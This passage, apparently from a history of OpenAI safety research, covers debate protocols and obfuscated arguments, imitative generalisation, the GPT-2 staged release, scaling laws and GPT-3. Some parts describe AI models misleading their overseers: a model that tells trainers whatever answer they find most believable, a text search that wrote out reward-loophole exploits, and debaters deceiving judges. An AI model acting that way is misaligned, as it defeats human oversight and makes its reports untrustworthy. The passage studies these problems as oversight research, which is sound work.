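
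The post explored one way for Bob to respond, which is to test Alice on questions whose answers he secretly knows. For example, if Alice claims to know which ranges contain factors of a large number, Bob can multiply two primes and show the product to a fresh copy of Alice. Because he knows the factors, he can expose a bluff. This only works if Bob can produce such questions, called trapdoors, and Alice can't tell them from the real ones. Bob can't do this for some problems, such as proof-of-work puzzles, where making up a puzzle together with its solution can be as hard as solving one.

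Barnes replied that it might be more promising to show that obfuscated arguments are possible only in recognisable circumstances. Such an argument has to spread the chance of error over many end claims. This is easy when the claim is about a number's factors, but she thought it might often be difficult for other claims, because a lie about something like a translation would soon lead to a contradiction.

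### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, took a different approach, in which the second debater never has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. In outline, the protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches the answer.
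2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or accepts it, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. A program draws "true" or "false" for every subclaim according to Bob's probabilities and works out whether the original claim would follow. The difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability decides how much Alice wins or loses on the bet.
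5. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the next claim, and the stakes rise.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict settles the final bet.

Bob loses whatever Alice wins. To make money, Alice has to say where Bob's probabilities are wrong and in which direction, so she gains nothing if neither of them can find a flaw.

In the argument with 1,024 end claims, Bob knows that F is false and gives it a probability of zero. When Alice splits F into two claims, Bob says that exactly one is false, with equal chances for each. He answers this way for ten rounds, and Alice can never find an inconsistency. Bob gives the final claim a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. If Alice bets that the claim is more likely to be true than Bob says, she usually wins 1/1,024 of the stake but loses 1,023/1,024 of it in the rare case that the claim is false, so her average gain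 is zero. In the older form of debate, Bob would have had to guess where the error was and would almost always have lost.

This protection can also hurt honest provers, because Bob can give low probabilities to the subclaims of a correct argument. Some correct arguments no longer support their conclusions if their subclaims are even slightly doubtful. The theorem therefore requires the honest argument to be stable, meaning that if every subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the main claim's probability is off by at most ρε. Suppose an argument has ten true subclaims and Bob is 1 percentage point off on each. If the conclusion needs all ten, Bob's probability for it can be 10 points off, so ρ is 10. If any two thirds of them are enough, it can be at most 3 points off, so ρ is at most 3.

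The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026. In the corrected version, with *d* the number of rounds, the average payoffs are

Honest Alice: at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, against any Bob

Any Alice, against a suitable Bob: at most P(correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where P(correct) is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly and η is a small margin. An Alice who is right 70 per cent of the time thus earns only about 70 per cent of what an honest Alice would. The first line requires stability, and it also requires Alice to know the answer to every subclaim in the honest argument. The second line needs neither, so even an unstable or obfuscated argument cannot make lying pay.

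Stability also determines how often training would produce a useful signal. With five rounds and ten subclaims per round, an opponent choosing at random in the older game would find a single flaw once in 100,000 debates. Under the new protocol, if ρ is 3, the opponent would find it once in hundreds of debates.

The second line is less practical than it looks. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice, but the proof constructs this Bob using the correct answers. Nobody has those answers in the cases that matter, so training would have to find such a Bob another way. The bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, and for ten subclaims it includes a factor of at least a million. The result concerns average payoffs, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question.

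To make arguments stable, the researchers suggest collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a vote. They compare this to code review, where a reviewer may suspect a bug but be unable to find it by reading, and so ask for tests. If the programmer provides enough tests, doubts about any single one no longer matter. But the protocol has no way to check that the pieces of evidence are independent. If they all share the same mistake, voting can make a false claim look well supported.

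### How much the new protocol settles

Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title a bit misleading and thought the protocol did not solve the 2020 examples. The 2025 version required the error in a main claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which ruled out any argument where errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected version allows such arguments, but if a conclusion needs all of its subclaims, ρ equals their number and the training signal is no better than with random choices.

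Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked why the result was not more significant, since it shows that obfuscation need not make lying a winning strategy. Barnes answered that she had never thought safety was the difficult part, because a judge can always ignore every argument that might be obfuscated and so avoid being fooled. The hard part was telling these arguments apart from long honest ones, so that people could still use the honest ones. I think they disagree less than it sounds.

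 Brown-Cohen and Irving had themselves written that their work does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments, and Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment.

Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments would be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. She acknowledged that the debaters in her own experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she mentioned a likely counterexample from Christiano, a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. Such a model may know what a sentence means without having a short argument for it. The second hope was a protocol that could identify when debaters would be able to tell which branch contains a flaw. A mathematician can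 often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is plausible, but nobody can see quickly whether a range of possible factors contains an actual one.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge, such as two copies of one model. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, the guarantee would fail. Irving also called systematic human bias a big issue, because a person gives the final verdict.

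Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate and found that the players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. They concluded that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium even when ordinary training doesn't reach it.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) dropped the second debater because they were uneasy about assuming two equally able systems, one of them truthful. In their main setting, a single untrusted system convinces the judge that it has carried out a long computation correctly. The computation must be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements in it are wrong. The judge can then rely on spot checks. If changing the result requires errors in at least 1 per cent of the judgements, 500 random checks will catch a wrong result more than 99 per cent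 of the time, whether there are ten thousand judgements or a billion. Most of the protocol's complexity comes from preventing the system from lying about which questions would have come up in the computation.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right means little. If a computation lacks robustness, developers might add it by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But no protocol with a single system can efficiently check every computation that relies on outside judgements. When a result does depend on every answer, the judge has to check them all, just as only a full search is certain to find the one false claim among 1,024.

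## Learning background knowledge that people can inspect

Obfuscated arguments were one reason the team looked beyond debate in 2020. Another was that debate checks reasoning, but much of what a neural network learns does not come from reasoning. Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and generalising from data. The only support for something learned from data may be that it has worked before, which gives a judge no steps to check.

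Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One debater says a problem is best solved using conservation of energy, and the other prefers to work out the forces. Each claims, from experience with many problems rather than a logical argument, that one approach worked better. They could repeatedly halve the set of past problems, as with the count of primes, until they disagreed about a single one. Barnes considered this impractical because the debaters would have to go back to the training data whenever such a claim came up.

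### Inaccessible information

In June 2020, Christiano described the wider problem as one of inaccessible information. Suppose a model is very good at predicting what Alice will say next, partly because it keeps track of what she is thinking. Information about what she will say is accessible because people can check the predictions, but they can't directly check a claim about her thoughts. Such a claim could still be accessible if a model trained only on questions people can check also correctly answered questions they can't check, but Christiano did not think people could count on that.

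Trainers might try to learn Alice's thoughts by rewarding the model for plausible, consistent descriptions of them. A model could earn this reward by stating what it knows about Alice, or by working out which answer the trainers would find most believable. Christiano feared that the second, dishonest method might be easier to learn, because a model that already predicts people well needs to learn little more to predict its trainers. This method would also pass any test the trainers devised, since it always gives the answer that scores best.

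Christiano compared people who can use only accessible information to a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on an easily measured result. The company would use up whatever it did not measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. Similarly, people who could ask their AI systems only questions whose answers they could check might lose out to systems that act on all the information they have. He doubted that amplification or debate could solve this problem on their own.

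### Searching for a text that explains the data

A month later, Christiano was more optimistic. In *Learning the prior* (2020), he proposed having a computer search for a written summary of what can be learned from the data. People could then use the summary to answer new questions.

A prior is what a learner believes before seeing the data. Many rules can fit the same examples, and the prior determines which ones the learner favours. A neural network has an implicit prior that depends on technical details of its training and can be very different from a person's. This matters most when new cases differ from the training examples.

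Christiano started with an easy version of the task. Suppose someone has a set of past forecasting questions with known answers and wants to answer questions about the coming years. If both sets are small, the person can study the old questions and answer the new ones without machine learning. If there are too many new questions, the person can answer a random sample and train a network to imitate those answers. The network then handles only questions like those it was trained on, and the person judges how the past answers apply to the future.

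This stops working when the past data contain billions of examples, too many for anyone to study. Christiano's solution was to give the person a text, z, containing a few pages of background knowledge. It might describe forecasting methods and give estimates, for example that each person with a certain disease infects between two and three others. The computer looks for the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

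Prior(z) is how probable the person thinks z is before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability the person gives to y, the correct answer to question x, assuming z is true. Σ means adding these terms up over all the past examples. By Bayes' rule, the z with the highest total is the one the person should consider most probable after seeing all the data, even though the person only has to think about one example at a time.

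Even so, the search would require far more judgements than people could make. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, published in January 2021, Barnes described a simplified version in which three models imitate people:

1. People judge how plausible different versions of z are, and one model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People judge how likely an answer is if z is true, and another model learns to predict those.
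3. The computer uses both models to search for the best z. People keep supplying judgements about the versions it is considering, so that the models stay accurate.
4. People use the best z to answer a sample of the new questions.
5. A third model learns to imitate these answers and handles the remaining questions.

People are bad at stating such probabilities directly, so Barnes suggested asking them to compare pairs of options, as the team had done with reward models.

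### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrated the method with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. Every husky in the photographs that already have labels is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass.

Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other is that any picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. Ordinary training doesn't favour the first rule, so the network may fail to recognise a husky on grass. People would choose the first rule even if they had never heard of huskies, because they know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on the ground beneath it.

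Here is the calculation with made-up numbers. Suppose people give the description of the dog a prior probability of 1 in 10 and the snow rule 1 in 10,000. With either rule, they give the correct label a probability of 97 per cent on each of 100 photographs. Using natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Candidate for z | Log prior | Fit to 100 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky looks like a wolf | −2.30 | −3.05 | −5.35 |
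| A husky is a picture with snow | −9.21 | −3.05 | −12.26 |

This process selects the description of the dog. People then use that description to label some of the new photographs, including huskies on grass, and the third model learns from those labels.

The prior counts only once, but the fit to the data counts for every photograph. If the snow rule let people give the correct label a probability of 99 per cent instead of 97, it would score higher than the better description after about 340 photographs. A third candidate, which describes the dog and adds that the labelled huskies happened to be photographed on snow, could prevent this if the search found it.

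Barnes acknowledged that nobody needs this method to identify dogs, since people could buy a guidebook or study the labelled photographs themselves. The method would be useful where the patterns are too complicated for people to learn from a few examples.

### A text too long to read

z might have to be as long as a library to contain everything a powerful model has learned. Christiano suggested that two models could debate what to predict if everything in z were true, quoting short passages to a judge who had read almost none of it. Amplification could serve the same purpose. If z was too long to store, another model could produce any part of it on request. Christiano doubted that one continuous text would work, and preferred a tree in which each complicated idea leads to slightly simpler ones until a person can understand them.

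z would in turn help debaters. In the physics example, they could check z for when to use energy or forces, instead of returning to the data. Barnes told Filan that debates could then end either in a step of reasoning or in something in z that had been learned from data. She thought it plausible that this combination covered every way of knowing things, but she was not confident.

But relying on debate to read z also brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. In later comments on his proposal, Christiano said he had moved away from using a z much larger than the network it was meant to replace. A network's parameters already condense its training data, so he expected a z of about that size to be enough. He decided to work first on the case where a person has plenty of time to read all of it. His main reservation was that such a z would probably have to look a lot like the network itself,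 in which case the proposal might just restate the original problem.

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes gave the example of a blind person labelling the dog photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to calculate the edges of objects from individual pixels and would be extremely long. Instructions for predicting how proteins fold could be even harder to write, because people have no intuition for the subject.

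Barnes therefore suggested that z could be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. A note might say that one unit responds to dogs' ears. People could then use the network without understanding every calculation. But the notes might be wrong. If a note called the part that detects snow a "husky detector", people who trusted it would still label all the training photographs correctly. Only the prior could expose the mistake. Someone inspecting the network would see that this part responded to snow without any sign of ears, a tail or a fluffy coat, and would judge the note implausible. This check depends on people understanding the network well enough to notice the mistake, which is much harder for a large model than for a few dog features.

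This brought the proposal close to the work of OpenAI's Clarity team. Chris Olah had suggested that people could study the inside of a trained network and use the knowledge it contains themselves, without ever deploying the network. Barnes's version would search directly for knowledge in a form people can understand, instead of training a network and then interpreting it. The Clarity team had already built a public collection of images showing what parts of image-recognition networks respond to, and according to Barnes, its members learned a lot about dog breeds from it.

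### Can the search succeed?

The easiest z to find might be an instruction to copy the answers of a large neural network. It would fit the training data very well, but on new questions people would again have to trust the network. Barnes told Filan that the prior had to penalize this z enough that any z explaining some of what the network had learned would score higher. She did not know how to represent knowledge in a way that made this possible.

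Searching over text is also difficult. Engineers train a network by calculating how a small change in each of its numbers would affect the result, then adjusting all the numbers accordingly. This does not work directly on text because words do not change by small amounts. Christiano suggested having people propose improvements to z and training a model to imitate how they explore. To be competitive, the whole search would have to be nearly as easy as training an ordinary network on the same data.

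The method also depends on people having a good prior. One reader of Barnes's post objected that people judge the probability of even simple statements badly, which is a large part of why they need science. The reader also did not see how anyone could assign a probability to z as a whole, since it would contain many claims that affect one another. Barnes replied that people would only have to say whether a change made z more or less plausible, and that amplification could help them. They could also use a neural network's prior if they decided it was better than their own. This answers the objection in principle, but it assumes that people can recognise a better prior.

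Even a perfect z would leave some risks. In a comment on *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo described a model that learns from N human answers and then has to give 10N answers by itself. If each answer has a 1 in 10N chance of being disastrous, the model has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through training without a disastrous answer, and then about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that his method ensured only good average behaviour, but said that without something like z, people might not even know which answers were good.

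### Few experiments

Barnes called imitative generalisation a research proposal, not an algorithm. In April 2021 she told Filan that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, although Christiano was "vaguely optimistic" that someone would find one. Irving raised further issues in a 2022 follow-up. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, written partly to explain these issues, treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for alignment. Christiano kept working on the underlying problem after leaving OpenAI, including in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

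No published experiment appears to have tested the full procedure, but a few have tried related ideas. Biddulph and Carroll improved a language model's performance by searching for better written instructions, without changing the model's weights. The tasks had loopholes in their rewards, and the search produced instructions that described in plain language how to exploit them. The researchers could delete the unwanted passages before using the model. This shows that a search over text can find effective strategies and leave them readable. But the search selected instructions for high reward rather than for how plausible people found them, and a model, not a person, used the instructions.

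*From Weights to Words* (2026) gave people a more active part by letting each participant correct a profile of their preferences that the researchers' method had inferred. The corrections made the method's predictions more accurate. This was an easier test than asking people to correct a summary of something they had never understood, because people know their own preferences unusually well.

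## Safety researchers in GPT-2, scaling laws and GPT-3

All of the team's proposals needed language models that could follow an argument in ordinary text, and no such model existed in 2017. OpenAI built such models over the next three years. People with safety roles did a good part of that work, alongside researchers who had started working on language models earlier.

### Who did what

According to *What just happened?*, the first GPT model, from 2018, was mainly the project of Alec Radford and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It had about 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Amodei, who became OpenAI's research director, pushed for much larger versions, arguing in part that they would help alignment research. Others at OpenAI and elsewhere disputed this. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175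 billion.

The GPT-2 paper has six authors, with Radford first, Jeff Wu second, and Amodei and Sutskever last. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), give more detail, listing what each author did. OpenAI's policy staff led the writing of a separate report on how the company released GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

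| Person | GPT-2 and its release | Scaling laws | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-author | Guided the project | Designed and led the research |
| Jeff Wu | Co-author of the paper and the release report | Prepared text data | Built the models and training software |
| Daniel Ziegler | | | Built the models and training software |
| Tom Brown | | Worked on the network's code | Built the models and ran training experiments |
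| Sam McCandlish | | Led the research with Kaplan | Led the analysis of scaling |
| Jared Kaplan | | Led the research with McCandlish | Predicted the gains from size and guided the choice of size |
| Tom Henighan | | Tested an older type of network | Built tests of the model's abilities |
| Amanda Askell | Co-author of the release report | | Ran tests with human readers |
| Jack Clark | Co-author of the release report | | Led the analysis of social effects |
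| Alec Radford | First author of the paper | Worked on code and text data | Advised, and first showed that language models learn from examples in a prompt |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-author | | Advised, and argued early for scaling |

Wu and Ziegler belonged to the Reflection team. Brown had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University. Brown and colleagues also thanked Christiano and Irving for early discussions of scaling, Ouyang for advice on the tests with human readers, Voss for help with running evaluations, and Lowe for comments on drafts. Of the seven people Hilton counted in the Reflection team at the end of 2020, all but Stiennon appear in the GPT-3 paper, though only Wu and Ziegler helped build the model.

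### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and it could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* but withheld the trained model because of concerns about malicious use. Staff were worried about fake news, emails impersonating other people and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI published a much smaller version at once and larger ones over the next nine months:

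| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI planned this schedule from the start. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had chosen staged release over publishing the full model in February. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI first decided to withhold the full model and changed its position in May. Either way, the delay gave OpenAI time to study each version before publishing a larger one, and gave others time to prepare.

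OpenAI worked with four outside research groups, which could use the larger models before the public. For Cornell University's study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article from its opening paragraphs, then picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time. They found the two larger models' stories credible around 75 per cent of the time, statistically similar to the real articles. In a second study without hand-picking, going from 355 to 774 million parameters made more difference than going from 774 million to 1.5 billion. Many readers noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. If these results are typical, most of GPT-2's ability to produce believable fake news was already public in August, three months before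 the last release.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. It quickly picked up the ideology of each, and its output became much harder for GROVER, another language model, to detect. But GROVER almost never mistook human writing for machine text, so if it flagged even one or two per cent of an account's posts, there was reason to suspect that the account was using a language model. Groups at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin were still studying bias and detection when the final report came out.

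OpenAI built its own detector, which recognised text from the largest GPT-2 about 95 per cent of the time. Half of the test passages were machine-written, and the detector's flags would be less reliable where machine text is rarer. If only 100 of 10,000 posts came from a machine and the detector misclassified about 5 per cent of each kind, it would catch 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 written by people, so only about one flagged post in six would be machine-written. Solaiman and colleagues thought platforms would also need other signals, such as how fast an account posts and which accounts share an internet address.

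Solaiman and colleagues watched online forums where people discuss disinformation and fraud, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but little sign of anyone writing code for it. They attributed the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that they could learn little from forums about governments and other skilled groups, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

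One criticism of the policy was that other people could build the same model. Two researchers at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2 in August 2019, partly to prove this. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but decided against it after talking to researchers. GROVER's developers argued that publishing large models helps people defend against them, since GROVER was good at recognising its own output. Solaiman and colleagues replied that publication also makes misuse possible, and that detectors fail. Brian Baliat, a software engineer quoted in Synced (2019), believed that OpenAI's real reason for withholding the model was its new for-profit division.

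Others thought OpenAI was right to wait. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to produce and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

By November other organisations had released larger models, so withholding the last version of GPT-2 did not protect anyone from models of that size. OpenAI still kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. In their final report, Solaiman and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 had many good uses and that there was minimal evidence of planned misuse. They expected misusing such models to require less skill over time, and asked AI laboratories to tell one another more about unpublished work. Before the first announcement, OpenAI had not known whether or how soon anyone else would build a similar model.

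Little misuse of GPT-2 came to light, but that could mean that the delay helped, that the model was never very dazzlingly dangerous, or that nobody noticed the misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommend releasing models in stages, but that the method can easily fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the model leaked 12 days later.

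### Measuring how training grows

The idea that larger models would keep improving was based on measurements that OpenAI began in 2018. By 2019 OpenAI treated these measurements as safety work, under its Foresight subteam.

In *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, the historical pace of computer chips, it would have grown only sevenfold. They concluded that it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of the day. But according to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the computation used in the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the earlier pace would have meant about ten doublings.

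Computation on that scale requires many machines working on one network, and at the time researchers could find the useful number only by trial and error. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a way to predict it. At each step, a training program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which is a list of how the parameters should change to reduce the error. The program averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters. The average from a small batch is mostly noise. Larger batches make it more accurate, but doubling a batch that is already very large barely improves it. Machines can divide a batch among them, so the largest useful batch limits how many machines can help.

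The changeover comes at a batch size that McCandlish and colleagues called the gradient noise scale. In its simple form it is

B_noise = (sum of the variances of the gradient's components) / (squared length of the true gradient)

The numerator measures how much the examples disagree about what to change, and the denominator measures how strong their shared direction is. With a batch of B examples, the progress from one well-chosen step is

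progress = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B)

Suppose the noise scale is 1,000 examples. A training step makes 9 per cent of the maximum progress with a batch of 100, 50 per cent with a batch of 1,000, and 91 per cent with a batch of 10,000. Each tenfold increase in batch size requires ten times as many calculations per step, but the first multiplies progress per step by 5.5 and the second less than doubles it.

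The derivation relies on assumptions that McCandlish and colleagues called unfounded, so the evidence for the formula comes from experiments. They tested it on eight tasks, including image recognition and the video game Dota 2, and the formula predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. This was enough to explain why an AI Dota player could learn from batches of over a million moments of play, while image recognition used batches of tens of thousands of pictures. The noise scale also rose as a network improved, so better models could use more machines. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) presented this as removing one possible limit on the growth of AI systems.

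### The scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data or computation. Kaplan and colleagues measured these relationships for the Transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. They trained models on about 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well.

The error they measured, called the loss, depends on the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. It is the average of −ln(probability), so a model that gives every correct token a 10 per cent chance has a loss of 2.3. They found three formulas:

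L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, and C the computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is what a machine computes in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Each formula applies when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance. The third also requires the best model size for the available computation and a batch small enough to waste none of it.

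Formulas of this type are called power laws. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, a power law appears as a straight line, and the exponent gives its slope. To find the three lines, the researchers varied one quantity at a time:

- **Model size:** They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on the full dataset until they had nearly stopped improving.
- **Data:** They trained one large model on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset, and stopped each run when its loss on new text no longer fell.
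- **Computation:** They looked through all their runs for the model with the lowest loss at each amount of computation, then used the work on batch size to correct for inefficient batches.

Under the first formula, making a model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a 16 per cent reduction whatever the starting size. Going from 100 million to a billion parameters lowers the loss from 2.83 to 2.38 and raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token from 5.9 to 9.3 per cent.

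| What increases | Effect of a tenfold increase on the loss | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 16% lower | about 9,000-fold |
| Training data | 20% lower | about 1,500-fold |
| Computation | 11% lower | about a million-fold |

These are slow improvements for a great deal of money, but they were predictable. The trend in loss held as computation grew over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of the largest GPT-2, which has 48 narrower layers. Loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with loss on web pages, although the models had trained only on web pages. Kaplan and colleagues got these clean trends by excluding the parameters that convert tokens and their positions into numbers from their parameter counts. When they included them, the number of layers also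 seemed to matter.

Model size and data have to grow together. The researchers combined the first two formulas into one:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for model size and data, and N_c and D_c are constants. With the best-fitting values and 22 billion tokens of data, going from 100 million to a billion parameters lowers the loss by about 15 per cent. With a hundredth of the data, the same increase lowers the loss by less than 2 per cent, because the larger model has too little text to learn from. As a rule of thumb, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data.

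The scaling-law formulas describe measurements but do not explain them. They must eventually fail, because they predict that the loss will keep falling towards zero, which no model can reach because people do not write perfectly predictable text. Researchers also cannot tell from a lower loss which tasks a model will be able to do.

### Larger models or more text

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to spend a growing budget. With C for computation, the best model size and amount of data grew as

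N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With a hundred times more computation, developers should therefore train a model about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. They should stop training very large models long before the models finish improving. This advice shaped GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter.

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide computation between model size and data. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the DeepMind exponents as 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data. On those figures, a hundredfold increase in computation should make both the model and its training data about ten times as large, and existing large models had been trained on far too little text. The slides also mention weaknesses in the DeepMind study, including that it compared only two models at large scale and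 that its results curved slightly away from a power law at the highest budgets. Kaplan and colleagues had measured no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so their advice for models of GPT-3's size was an extrapolation. The correction changed how developers divided their computation, but did not weaken the case for using more of it.

### GPT-3 and learning from examples

GPT-3 was the first large test of the scaling laws. Brown and colleagues trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. They added books, Wikipedia and a newer version of GPT-2's data, and used the better sources more often. Training the largest model covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but less than half of the filtered web pages.

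Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which gives the size of the largest run:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or ten years' work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-2 had needed only tens of petaflop/s-days. Richard Ngo wrote in *What just happened?* that Amodei led the effort to use 10,000 graphics processors for the training. Brown and colleagues applied the earlier research on batches by measuring the noise scale during training to help them choose the batch size. The loss followed the predicted line, with small deviations, up to a hundred times more computation than the earlier measurements had covered.

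The researchers were more interested in how GPT-3 could often do a new task after reading a few examples in its prompt, the text that it continues. For instance, a user could write several English words with their French equivalents, then one more English word, and GPT-3 would supply the French. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. In-context learning changed none of the model's parameters, and its effect lasted only for that prompt. A prompt had room for 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples.

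| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| Questions people typed into Google (Natural Questions) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 44.5% |

In the passage test, the answer is always the last word of a sentence. Nothing in the passage indicates that the sentence ends there, so a language model may choose a word that would let it continue. After several examples, GPT-3 filled the gap with a single final word. With only one example it did worse than with none, because one was not enough to make the pattern clear. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones.

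Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its prompts or recognising tasks it had met in training. It must have learned to translate from its training text. But when they gave it definitions of invented words, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 used the words correctly in new sentences. This suggests that it learned something from the prompts, though they described only six examples.

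The model did badly on other tasks. It scored 51 per cent at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, about the same as guessing, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Some of its good scores were also doubtful, because test questions can turn up on the web. The researchers had tried to remove these from the training data, but a bug left many in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they compared scores on questions that did and did not overlap with the training text. The overlap made little difference on most tests, and they marked or left out the results they did not trust.

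### What the GPT-3 paper covered on harms

Askell and Girish Sastry tested whether people could recognise GPT-3's writing. They gave each model the titles and subtitles of 25 news stories and had it write an article of about 200 words for each. About 80 people in the United States judged each model's articles mixed with the real ones. They were right 86 per cent of the time about a deliberately bad model, 76 per cent about the smallest GPT-3 model and 52 per cent about the largest, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The result was the same for articles of about 500 words. GPT-3's articles sometimes contained factual errors that could have shown a model wrote them, but the readers had no chance to check the facts.

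Brown and colleagues called this result concerning because better text makes spam, fraud and disinformation cheaper. They did not consider the danger immediate. Since the release of GPT-2 they had found no successful misuse by the less skilled groups they watched, and the security analysts they consulted had seen no change in the operations of state-backed groups. One obstacle to misuse was unreliability, since somebody has to read everything a program produces if even 1 per cent of it is nonsense. Brown and colleagues expected later models to be reliable enough to remove this obstacle.

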